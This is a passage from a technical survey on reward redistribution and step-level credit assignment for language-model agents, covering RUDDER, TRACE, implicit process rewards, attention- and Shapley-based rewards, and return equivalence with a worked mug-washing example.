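A predictor can be exactly right at the end of every run and still produce no reward for the early steps. In many simulated environments, the final state contains everything that determines the score. For example, the last observation in the mug task might report that the requested mug is in the agent's hand and clean. A network trained to predict the score at the end of the run can use this observation alone. Its prediction then stays at 0.25 until the last step and jumps to 1, so washing the mug gets a reward of 0.75 and opening the cupboard gets 0. The final state is enough to predict the outcome, so the prediction doesn't depend on the earlier actions that caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away.

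To fix this, they give the network the differences between each state-action pair and the one before it, instead of full states. In their example, an agent has to pick up a key before it can open a door. The full state contains a marker that stays on for as long as the agent has the key, so a predictor can read it at the end. In the sequence of differences, the marker is nonzero only at the step where the agent picks up the key. The network has to store that event in memory to predict the reward later, so the reward goes to the pick-up.

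The argument assumes that the differences are statistically independent, so no later difference repeats information from an earlier one. Real environments only roughly meet this assumption. On Atari, the input combined the pixel difference between consecutive frames with the full current frame, which can still show the results of earlier actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found explaining away in the basketball game Double Dunk, where the average score at the end of training was −5.1 with RUDDER and −0.3 without it.

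### RUDDER's experiments

The first tests used three small artificial tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of an older family of methods. Arjona-Medina and colleagues ran 100 trials per setting and counted the episodes needed to reach 90 percent of the best possible return.

- In Grid World, an agent can defuse a bomb, which pays 1,000 at the end with probability one half, or run away at once for small immediate rewards. Temporal-difference learning has to carry the late reward back through many steps.
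- In The Choice, only the first decision matters, and random events afterwards add their own amounts to the final reward. Monte Carlo learning has to average out all of that noise.
- In Trace-Back, the best first two moves cost 50 immediately and bring 150 at the end, while all other moves earn 50 and nothing more. This tests how fast a method carries information about a late reward back to the start.

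RUDDER was significantly faster than the methods it was compared with on all three tasks, and its lead grew with the delay. In Trace-Back with a delay of 6 steps, RUDDER needed 996 episodes on average, while Q-learning with eligibility traces, a form of temporal-difference learning, needed 14,720. With a delay of 20 steps, the averages were 1,049 and 186,874. Several comparison methods used the same LSTM's predictions as additional rewards while keeping the original late reward. The best of them still needed 35,852 episodes at a delay of 20 steps, which supports replacing the late reward instead of adding to it.

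The Trace-Back comparison leaves out Monte Carlo learning, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues say solves the task very quickly. It therefore shows an advantage over methods that pass value estimates backwards, but not over every simple alternative. All three tasks were also small enough for the action values to be stored in a table.

The second set of experiments added RUDDER to PPO on 52 Atari games, with 200 million frames of training and three random seeds per game. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and the PPO baseline on 20. RUDDER's final score was higher on 29 games and the baseline's on 23. The gains were much clearer in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because success depends on a delayed reward. RUDDER raised the final score from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris and from 820 to 1,350 in Venture. It made no difference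 in Skiing, where the reward also comes late.

In the paper's analysis of individual games, RUDDER had moved reward to useful actions that would otherwise have received none, such as surfacing for oxygen in Seaquest. Most failures came from the LSTM. It learned slowly in Breakout, overfitted to the first levels of Qbert and produced false rewards in Hero, where the final score was less than half the baseline's. The LSTM also processed 512-step stretches instead of whole games. When a stretch ended before the game did, the training target used PPO's value estimate for the reward still to come, so part of the target was itself a prediction.

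### Labelling every prefix of an agent's run

For a language-model agent, the simplest way to train such a predictor is to give every prefix of a finished run the run's terminal score as its label. The loss is the squared error over all prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big(R(\tau) - g(h_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

The best prediction for a prefix is the average score of the runs that share it, which is its value under the policy that produced the data. In the mug task, half of the runs that open the cupboard succeed, so the predictor learns 0.5 for that prefix without anyone judging whether opening the cupboard was a good idea.

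A language model with a small output layer, like SPA's scorer, can serve as the predictor. It takes the full text of the prefix as input, so it does not depend on a compressed memory as an LSTM does. Labelling every prefix also counteracts explaining away, because the input after step 1 does not yet include the final observation, and the predictor can reduce its error at that step only by using the choice between cupboard and drawer.

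A run of 50 steps provides 51 training examples but only one independent outcome. If each instruction occurs in only one run, a large model can memorize each instruction's outcome and predict it correctly at every prefix. The training error and every step's contribution on those runs are then zero. If each instruction has several runs with different outcomes, the model can't do this at the starting prefix, but it can still memorize runs from the point where they diverge.

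The same regression is a standard way to train the value estimate in PPO, called the critic. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* that without intermediate rewards or discounting, the temporal-difference error is the difference between consecutive values. That error is the residual $\delta_t$ in GAE, so a step's contribution is the advantage that GAE computes with $\lambda = 0$, provided that the last prediction equals the score.

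A critic usually learns alongside the agent from its latest runs, while developers can train an outcome predictor beforehand on many finished runs and then keep it fixed. An outcome predictor's errors also usually matter more, because they go directly into the rewards, whereas most of a critic's errors cancel out of the advantage when $\lambda$ is close to 1. Zhang therefore treats critics and similar scorers as predictive proxies unless someone has calibrated them, for example against the results of continuing the run from the same point.

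The choice of learning algorithm can also undo the redistribution. If an algorithm weights each action by the sum of all contributions from that step onwards, the sum telescopes to the final prediction minus the prediction before the action. GAE with $\lambda = 1$ gives the same result on the original score, so the agent is again penalized for opening the cupboard when it later fails to wash. The agent benefits from the redistribution only if the algorithm trains each action mainly on its own contribution. The zero expected future reward in RUDDER's theorem justifies training this way.

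### TRACE: differences without a trained outcome predictor

TRACE applies the difference rule to agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. It gets its values from a frozen copy of the language model the agent started from, rather than from a predictor trained on the outcomes of runs. After each tool call, this reference model receives the transcript so far and computes the probability that the correct answer $y^*$ comes next. The correct answer is available during training because the grader also uses it.

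Tao and colleagues average the log-probability over the answer's tokens and convert it into a remaining gap $d_t$, which shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. The value is the logarithm of the ratio between the initial gap and the present one:

$$d_t = \epsilon - \frac{1}{|y^*|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t), \qquad V(h_t) = \log \frac{d_0}{d_t}, \qquad \hat c_t = \log \frac{d_{t-1}}{d_t}.$$

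Here $|y^*|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\epsilon = 0.1$ prevents division by zero. Because of the ratio, the same increase in average log-probability gives a larger reward when little uncertainty is left. A rise from −0.2 to −0.1 gives a reward of about 0.41, while a rise from −5.1 to −5.0 gives only 0.02.

These one-step credits telescope to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, and a tool call that leaves the answer exactly as predictable as before adds nothing to the total. The total can be large and positive even when the terminal score is 0, for example if the agent finds the decisive document but then writes the wrong answer. This is because the value measures how well the transcript supports the correct answer for the reference model, while the agent's probability of success also depends on how it uses the evidence.

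The logarithm also changes how credit is divided. *TREEHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026), a related method, uses the change in the answer's log-probability to approximate $\log Q - \log V$, mainly to decide where in a run to try an alternative action. With exact success probabilities, opening the cupboard in the mug task doubles the probability from 0.25 to 0.5, and washing doubles it again. Both steps therefore earn $\log 2$, whereas ordinary differences give washing twice as much credit as opening the cupboard.

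One-step credit can miss a search that lists a useful link, because the answer becomes more predictable only when the agent opens the page. TRACE therefore gives each tool call a weighted average of the credits for that call and the next few:

$$\hat c_t^{(K)} = \frac{\hat c_t + \gamma\, \hat c_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}\, \hat c_{t+K-1}}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}},$$

with $K = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ in the main experiments. Near the end of a run, the average covers only the calls that remain. If opening a page earns 1 and the calls around it earn 0, the search just before it now receives 0.33 and the opening itself keeps 0.41.

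The $K$-step credits no longer telescope, and their total depends on when the progress happens. In the middle of a run, the shares of one call's credit add up to 1. The first call has no earlier calls before it to receive the other shares, so only 41 percent of its credit enters the total. Near the end, the averages cover fewer calls and each call has a larger weight, so the last call's credit is multiplied by about 1.7 in the total. The same piece of evidence therefore adds about four times as much to the total if the agent finds it with the last call instead of the first.

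TRACE also ties the credits to the actual outcome. The last three tool calls of a run receive extra credit proportional to GRPO's advantage for the whole run. Each tool call's training weight is then the run's advantage plus 0.2 times the call's credit, so the credits supplement the terminal score.

Tao and colleagues tested the method on questions with short answers that a program can check. They note that the probability of a reference answer may be a poor measure of progress when the correct output is long or open-ended, such as a software change across several files. The mug task would also need a different source of values, because its goal is a clean mug, with no answer text to predict. A predictor trained on terminal scores does not depend on a reference answer, but it needs enough finished runs with different outcomes to learn from.

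## Extracting step contributions from a model trained only on whole trajectories

The predictors in the previous section learn from a label at every prefix. Developers can also train a model only on complete trajectories and work out each step's contribution afterwards. They can derive these contributions from the model's probabilities, hidden layers or attention weights, or remove steps and score what remains. Researchers developed most of these methods for single written answers, where the units are tokens or sentences, and have since adapted some of them to agents.

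### The score as a ratio of two language models

A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a score written as a log-probability splits into one part per token or step. *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to build a scorer. It is called an implicit process reward model because it grades individual steps without being trained on step grades.

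The scorer is a language model $\pi_\phi$ that starts as a copy of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its rating of a run is the scaled logarithm of how much more probable the run has become:

$$r_\phi(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat c_t, \qquad \hat c_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_{t-1})}.$$

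The positive constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The probabilities of the environment's replies appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's actions. A step's contribution is positive if training made the step more probable.

With a label $\ell$ of 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ell \log \sigma(r_\phi(\tau)) + (1-\ell)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(\tau))\big)\big],$$

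where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss raises the rating of correct runs and lowers that of wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues also use the pairwise loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. That loss depends only on the difference between the two ratings.

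They trained their scorers on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight sampled solutions each, and set $\beta$ to 0.05. Their main comparison was Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by continuing the solution from that point several times. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 extra generations. In total, Math-Shepherd used 38.8 times as much computation as the log-ratio method.

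Yuan and colleagues then had each scorer choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to a new problem, rating every solution by its worst step. The average accuracy was 48.4 percent with the cross-entropy loss, 50.4 percent with the pairwise loss and 47.8 percent with their version of Math-Shepherd. Scoring with the log-ratio method requires running a reference model as well as the trained one, which raised the total computing time by half when a small model generated the solutions and by a tenth when a 70-billion-parameter model did. Leaving out the reference model during scoring did not lower the accuracy.

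### What a partial sum represents

The contributions up to a given step add up to a kind of average over everything that could follow. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \hat c_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(\tau)/\beta} \,\big|\, h_t\big],$$

where the reference model completes the run from $h_t$. The quantity inside the average is the probability ratio of the whole run, which is the ratio of the prefix times the ratio of the continuation. To average the second factor, one weights each continuation by its probability under the reference model. That probability cancels the denominator and leaves the probabilities under $\pi_\phi$, which add up to 1. Only the ratio of the prefix remains, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is the sum on the left.

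Yuan and colleagues call the partial sum an action value, but the exponential gives good outcomes more weight than an ordinary average does. They show that the sum lies between the average rating and the best rating still reachable, approaching the average for large $\beta$ and the best for small $\beta$. They argue that this helps because the average of a weak model's continuations underestimates a step and the maximum overestimates it, but a value between two biased estimates can still be inaccurate. The proposition also holds for any pair of language models, even untrained ones, because it uses the model's own rating of the outcome on both sides, not the actual score.

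At the start of a run the partial sum is empty, so the average of $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ over the reference model's runs is always 1. The ratings therefore cannot equal the scores when all scores are between 0 and 1 and some are positive. At best they equal the scores minus a constant. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the relation, which in the notation used here is

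$$R(\tau) = r_\phi(\tau) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(\tau)/\beta}\big].$$

The constant depends only on the instruction, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same one.

For the mug task, suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference is the agent's own policy, and the scorer matches the scores up to this constant. One run in four succeeds, so $Z = 0.25e + 0.75 = 1.43$ and $\log Z = 0.357$. After the agent opens the cupboard, half of the continuations succeed, and the exponential average is $\log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620$. Opening the cupboard therefore contributes $0.620 - 0.357 = 0.263$, the idle step contributes 0, and washing contributes $1 - 0.620 = 0.380$. These contributions sum to 0.643, which is 0.357 less than the successful run's score of 1. The missing 0.357 corresponds to the starting prediction of 0.25 in the difference method.

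As $\beta$ grows, the two contributions approach the true advantages, 0.25 and 0.5. At $\beta = 0.05$, the cupboard and the washing contribute only 0.035 each, while skipping the wash contributes $-0.965$ and opening the drawer contributes $-0.931$. The exponential average is then close to the best outcome still reachable, so a correct step can hardly raise it and a fatal mistake removes almost all of it.

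The cross-entropy loss moves the ratings even further from the scores, because the loss keeps falling as the trained model makes failed runs less probable. If a quarter of the reference model's runs succeed and $\beta$ is 0.05, the ratings of new successful runs can average at most 0.07, which the logistic function maps to 0.52. These ratings can rank runs but are poor estimates of the probability of success.

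Another result from Yuan and colleagues raises doubts about the ratings themselves. If the log-ratio were higher for every correct solution than for every wrong one, solutions sampled from the scorer would be correct at least as often as those from the reference model. The reference model solved 45.2 percent of the test problems, but the scorers trained with the cross-entropy and pairwise losses solved only 28.6 and 25.8 percent, respectively. This suggests that the scorers also give high ratings to some wrong solutions that the reference model rarely writes. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that training on a trajectory's total score only weakly determines the scores of its individual parts.

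### The log-ratio in agent training

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents that shop online, carry out household tasks and conduct simulated science experiments. It computes one log-ratio per agent action and trains on 16 complete runs per task. The environments report how much of the task the agent completed, so *AgentRM* replaces the cross-entropy loss with the squared difference between $r_\phi(\tau)$ and this progress score.

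Even a perfectly flexible scorer cannot eliminate that gap, because the average of $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ must equal 1. In the mug task with $\beta = 1$, the closest fit gives the successful run a total of 0.50 and each failed run −0.24. The contributions fail the sum condition, and the difference between success and failure shrinks from 1 to 0.74.

Xia and colleagues used the scorer to pick the best of five runs on nine kinds of task, six of which it had not seen in training. The average score was 54.7, compared with 52.7 for a single run without random sampling. A reward model trained on step values from a tree search reached 61.5. The tree search has to restart the agent from many intermediate points, which the log-ratio method avoids. Avoiding these restarts did not reduce accuracy in the mathematics experiments, but here the log-ratio method scored almost seven points lower than the model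 trained with tree search.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes iStar, a method that uses the log-ratio during training. The agent attempts each task several times, and a checker or a reward model sorts the runs into better and worse ones. The scorer learns from pairs of these runs with the DPO loss. Its reference is the previous version of the agent, which changes as training proceeds, so a step's reward measures how much more likely the action is under the scorer than under that recent version.

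Liu and colleagues standardize the step rewards by subtracting the mean of all steps in the group of runs and dividing by the standard deviation. They then add the result, $A^S$, to the advantage of the whole run:

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \alpha A^S(a_t).$$

Once standardized, the rewards no longer add up to the run's log-ratio. They don't add up to its score either, which enters separately through $A^E$. The method needs no extra runs, but developers have to train a second language model alongside the agent. It raised the success rate on the WebShop benchmark from 77.4 to 86.5 percent. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a similar reward for each turn of a conversation with a user, which can also be normalized to stabilize training.

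The theory in *From r to Q* (2024) assumes that an action fully determines what comes next. This holds when a model adds a word to a written solution, but not when an agent calls a tool. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) show that when replies are random, the log-ratios and the starting constant no longer add up to the score. The missing term is the effect of chance in the environment's replies, which is also the difference between a change in value and an advantage. Action probabilities cannot capture this term because the agent chooses each action before it sees the reply.

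In exchange, each log-ratio isolates the quality of the action. Oh and colleagues prove that the log-ratio exactly equals an advantage if $\pi_\phi$ is the best policy under an objective that rewards success and penalizes departures from the reference. In a random environment, advantages cannot satisfy the sum condition in every run, because that would require assigning the effect of luck to some step.

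Oh and colleagues therefore train no scorer. They compare an agent trained with reinforcement learning to the model it started from. In one test, they trained an agent on two puzzle games and used the log-ratios between the two models to pick one of 128 runs for each of 64 starting positions. In Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, the chosen run succeeded every time. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80 percent of the time, the choice was better than random but far from the best possible. This is because picking a successful run there requires information about luck, which the log-ratio leaves out.

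### Reading a reward model after every token

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback already train a reward model to score complete answers, using people's choices between two answers. The model processes an answer token by token, and a small output layer converts its internal state after the last token into a score. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* introduces RED, which applies this output layer after every token and uses the change in the score as that token's contribution. As in the difference method, the contributions add up to the final score minus the initial one, which here is the score for the prompt alone. The reward model already computes all the internal states when it scores the answer, so RED needs no retraining and very little extra computation.

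Unlike an outcome predictor, the reward model is trained on people's comparisons of complete answers, so no label determines its score for a partial one. If it treats a partial answer as finished, it estimates the score for stopping there, not the score to expect from continuing. In the mug task, an agent that stops after opening the cupboard has failed, so such a model, even if perfectly accurate on finished runs, would output 0 until the agent washes the mug. The washing step would then receive the entire score. Scores for partial essays or summaries may be more useful, because each sentence can improve the quality.

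RED's published tests all use single answers. In a question-answering test with LLaMA, PPO reached an average reward of 1.46 with the ordinary final reward and 3.48 with RED. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the RED-trained model to the starting model in 59.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 33.5 percent for the model trained with ordinary PPO. With the newer LLaMA3, RED raised wins from 38.0 to 44.5 percent, but losses rose almost as much, from 25.5 to 31.5 percent. *RED* (2024), another version of the paper, adds a third base model, Qwen2.5-7B.

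### Attention weights

A language model's attention layers combine information from different parts of a text, and the attention weights determine how much each part counts. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) take the weights that the last layer of a reward model gives to each token when it computes the score. They average these over the layer's parallel components and rescale them to add up to 1. Each token's contribution is its weight times the score, so the contributions satisfy the sum condition. The method adds almost no computation.

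Attention weights are never negative, so every step's contribution has the same sign as the run's score. In the mug task, a failed run scores 0, so every step in it receives 0, including opening the wrong drawer. In a successful run, the idle step receives a positive reward if the model gives it any attention.

*AttnSR* (2026) takes the weights from the agent itself. While the training program recomputes the probabilities of the agent's actions, it records how strongly each step attends to earlier actions and observations in six of the model's layers. It then traces relevance back from the last step. The last step has relevance 1, and an earlier step $k$ receives

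$$u_k = 0.85 \sum_{j>k} u_j\, G_{jk},$$

where $G_{jk}$ is the average attention from step $j$ to the action and observation of step $k$. A step can therefore be relevant even if the last step does not attend to it directly. For example, the last step might attend to an observation in the middle of the run that the agent obtained by using an earlier search result.

After a correction for the tendency to favour recent steps, the method combines the layers and turns the relevances into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1. Each step before the last one then receives

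$$s_k = 0.25\, C\, \big(R(\tau) - \bar R\big)\, p_k,$$

where $\bar R$ is a running average of recent scores. The factor $C$, between 0 and 1, is larger when the attention is concentrated on a few steps and the layers agree.

These signed rewards are added to the terminal score, and their total stays between −0.25 and 0.25 however long the run is. The method therefore breaks the sum condition, and *AttnSR* states that it may change which policy is best. If $\bar R$ is 0.25 and $C$ is 1 in the mug task, the successful run receives 1.19 in total and each failed run receives −0.06. All intermediate steps in a run get rewards of the same sign, so opening the cupboard is penalized when the agent takes the right mug but leaves it dirty.

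The method needs no extra runs or separate reward model, but the work of collecting attention grows with the square of the run's length. The published experiments did not measure the added time or memory. In one of them, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 91.2 to 97.1 percent.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the steps of a run. A function $v(S)$ gives the value of having only the steps in the set $S$, and a step's share is its average effect when the steps join the set one by one in every possible order:

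$$\hat c_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in $S$ come before step $i$.

This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set.
- Symmetry: two steps that always have the same effect receive the same share.
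- Null player: a step that never has an effect receives 0.
- Linearity: if the value is the sum of two separate scores, each share is the sum of the shares for those scores.

However, the axioms do not determine $v$, so we also have to choose how to treat the steps outside $S$. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2025), which uses Shapley values to train language models, suggests that $v(S)$ would ideally be the expected score when the steps in $S$ stay fixed and the policy resamples the others.

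With this definition, the empty set in the mug task has a value of 0.25. Fixing either the cupboard or the washing raises it to 0.5, and fixing both raises it to 1. The cupboard adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and 0.5 if it is fixed after the washing, which averages to 0.375. Washing also gets 0.375, and the idle step gets 0. Together with the starting 0.25, the shares add up to 1. The table shows the contributions of steps 1 and 3 in all four runs.

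| Run | True advantages | Log-ratio, β = 1 | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| cupboard, idle, wash | +0.25, +0.5 | +0.263, +0.380 | +0.375, +0.375 |
| cupboard, idle, skip | +0.25, −0.5 | +0.263, −0.620 | +0.125, −0.375 |
| drawer, idle, wash | −0.25, 0 | −0.357, 0 | −0.375, +0.125 |
| drawer, idle, skip | −0.25, 0 | −0.357, 0 | −0.125, −0.125 |

Shapley values ignore the order in which the steps happened. Half of the orderings put the washing before the choice of mug, when washing still looks useful, so the agent gets 0.125 for washing the wrong mug. The advantages and the log-ratio condition on what the agent has already done and give 0 for that step. An equal split may fairly divide the result between two necessary actions, but it is a less accurate guide to what the agent should do at step 3.

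Cao and colleagues set the value of the empty set to 0 so that the shares add up to the full score. If the other values in the mug task stay the same, this spreads the starting 0.25 evenly over the three steps, so the idle step earns 0.083. That step is no longer a null player, because adding it to the empty set appears to raise the value from 0 to 0.25.

The main obstacle is that a run of $T$ steps has $2^T$ subsets, which is 1,024 for 10 steps and about $10^{15}$ for 50. To evaluate fewer subsets, Cao and colleagues group tokens into phrases or sentences and use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped members. When they compute a unit's value, they vary which other members of its group are present, but they include or exclude every other group as a whole. The number of evaluations then grows with the square of the number of units. They also avoid resampling by replacing the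 missing parts of the text with blanks and scoring the result with an ordinary reward model.

On three writing tasks, Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with PPO trained on the final reward alone. SCAR raised the average reward from 6.86 to 9.27 for film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries and from 6.93 to 7.31 for following instructions. Spreading the final reward evenly over the tokens gave 7.73, 1.68 and 6.17. In the summary task, phrase-level SCAR reached higher rewards than the alternatives in the same computing time, despite its extra evaluations. Token-level SCAR gained less reward per hour than the attention method of Chan and colleagues.

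These savings depend on a reward model that can score incomplete texts, and Cao and colleagues note that a program that only checks the final answer cannot do this. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies Shapley-based rewards to systems of several agents, which usually have far fewer members than a long run has steps. Resampling a single agent's steps would require new runs in the environment for each subset of steps, and some subsets would make no sense. For example, if the agent makes a different search, the link it clicked in the original run may no longer be on the page.

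## What matching the total guarantees

The methods described so far can divide the same score very differently. Washing the wrong mug, for example, contributes 0 under one method and 0.125 under another. These differences do not affect which policies are best, as long as the contributions add up to the terminal score in every run.

The proof is short. A policy's expected return is the average total reward over all possible trajectories, each weighted by the probability $P_\pi(\tau)$ that the policy $\pi$ produces it:

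$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\, R(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat c_t .$$

A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's reply probabilities. Neither depends on the reward scheme, as long as the agent does not see its rewards while acting. Replacing $R(\tau)$ with step rewards that add up to it therefore leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, so the same policies maximize it.

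This is the first theorem in the RUDDER paper. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two reward schemes strictly return-equivalent if, for each complete trajectory, both give the same total. They also define a weaker form, in which only each policy's average return has to match.

Matching the total preserves the ranking of all policies, including imperfect ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) recommends preserving the whole ranking where possible, because practical algorithms may never find the best policy. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that even poor redistributions "ensure correct learning", but also note that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove, because training may settle on a suboptimal one.

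Adding the same constant to every total, or multiplying every total by the same positive constant, doesn't change the ranking of policies. For example, the difference method's totals leave out the starting amount $g(h_0)$, which is the same for all policies. Other transformations of the score can change the ranking. A policy that always scores 0.6 has a higher average score than one that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. But if the contributions add up to the squared score, the first policy's total averages 0.36 and the second's averages 0.5, so the second ranks higher.

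### Redistribution and reward shaping

Before RUDDER, researchers had studied a closely related question in reward shaping, which gives a learner extra rewards to guide it towards a goal. These rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop that collected the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell traced well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that do not come from a potential function (*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, 1999).

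A potential function $\Phi$ attaches a number to each state, or here to each prefix. The extra reward for a step is the change

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1}).$$

Without a discount, the extra rewards telescope to $\Phi(h_T) - \Phi(h_0)$. An agent that loops back to the same state therefore gains no net extra reward from the loop. If the potential is 0 at the end of every run, the total changes only by $-\Phi(h_0)$, which the agent cannot influence. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse result that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best.

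If every contribution depends only on the prefix, redistribution is a form of potential-based shaping. Let $S_t = \hat c_1 + \dots + \hat c_t$ be the running total, and set $\Phi(h_t) = S_t$ before the last step and $\Phi(h_T) = 0$. The terminal score plus the shaping reward then gives

- $S_t - S_{t-1} = \hat c_t$ at every step before the last, and
- $R(\tau) - S_{T-1} = \hat c_T$ at the last step, by the sum condition.

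For the difference method, the potential is the current prediction minus the starting one. Skalse and colleagues prove a corresponding result for discounted tasks without a time limit, where the returns of all possible trajectories determine the rewards only up to a potential function that starts at 0. These returns don't constrain the rewards for transitions that can never occur.

Attention shares and Shapley values do not fit this form, because a step's share can depend on what happens later in the run. The proof at the start of this section still covers them, since it uses only the totals.

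Shaping can nevertheless change how an agent learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers learners that keep a table of estimated action values. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the action values, which the learner has to correct where it is wrong.

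### The policy gradient with redistributed rewards

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for SPA by looking at the policy gradient. They weight each action by the sum of the contributions from that step onwards, called the reward-to-go. Writing $\hat R(\tau)$ for the predicted total, this is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \hat c_k = \hat R(\tau) - S_{t-1}.$$

The agent's choice of $a_t$ cannot change $S_{t-1}$, so this term acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient. Every action is then weighted by the predicted total. If the predicted total equals the terminal score, the expected gradient is the same as before; otherwise, the gradient raises the predicted total instead of the score.

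Zhang describes SPA's contributions as increases in a progress score between 0 and 1. In the derivation, that score is the running total of the contributions. But SPA's scorer outputs the contributions directly, so their running total can fall outside that range.

Although the average gradient stays the same, its noise depends on the division. Take the decision to wash the mug after opening the cupboard, with the logistic parameter from the first section, so that the gradient of the log-probability is $+0.5$ for washing and $-0.5$ for skipping:

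| Contributions after the cupboard | Weight: wash, skip | Gradient estimate: wash, skip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the last step | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 for washing, −0.5 for skipping | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 for the idle step, the score minus 5 at the last step | −4, −5 | −2, 2.5 | 0.25 |

The second division removes the noise from this decision. The third is absurd but still correct on average, though its variance is 81 times that of the terminal score, so the agent needs 81 times as many runs for an equally precise estimate.

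No division reduces the noise at the first step, because the first action's reward-to-go is the whole total.

A critic can remove most of this noise, and an exact critic makes the division irrelevant. With redistributed rewards, the value of a prefix is the expected score minus what the agent has already received, $V'(h_t) = V(h_t) - S_t$. The residual that GAE uses is then

$$\delta'_t = \hat c_t + V'(h_t) - V'(h_{t-1}) = V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1}),$$

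and the contribution has cancelled out. Without a discount, every division based on prefixes therefore produces the same advantages at every setting of $\lambda$. A good division helps because $V'$ is easier to learn. Under RUDDER's optimal redistribution, for example, the expected future reward is zero after every action, so the critic has little left to learn.

While the critic is still inaccurate, a $\lambda$ below 1 biases the gradient. The bias depends on the division, so return equivalence does not prevent a bad division from doing harm. In the extreme case, the critic outputs 0 everywhere and $\lambda = 0$, so each action's weight is its own contribution. The third division in the table would then give the idle step a weight of 5 and washing the right mug a weight of −4.

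### SPA's argument about a perfect critic

Wang and colleagues argue that a single terminal reward hardly reaches early actions, as described in the first section. Their argument relies on a derivation in a second appendix, which assumes a perfect critic. There, the value at each step is the expected final reward multiplied by a power of the discount factor. Each value then equals the discounted next value, so every residual before the last step is zero.

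The derivation uses the same expected score at every step, but a real value changes whenever a step changes the chance of success. In the successful run of the mug task, a third of the total change in value comes at step 1.

The residuals of an exact critic are zero only on average. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove this for differences between consecutive action values, and the same reasoning applies to the values of prefixes. In the mug task, the first residual is $+0.25$ after the cupboard and $-0.25$ after the drawer. The policy gradient multiplies each residual by the gradient for the action that produced it, so one update makes the cupboard more likely and the other makes the drawer less likely, and the two reinforce each other instead of cancelling. If the residuals were zero in every run, no early action would have an advantage, so there would be no early credit to assign.

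A perfect critic would make redistribution unnecessary, because the contributions cancel out of its residuals. When the contributions satisfy the sum condition and there is no discount, any improvement they give over PPO must come from the critic's errors.

### Discounting

Discounting breaks the equivalence because it makes the total depend on when the agent receives each contribution. At a discount factor of 0.9, a score of 1 counts as 1 if the agent receives it at step 1, but as 0.81 at step 3.

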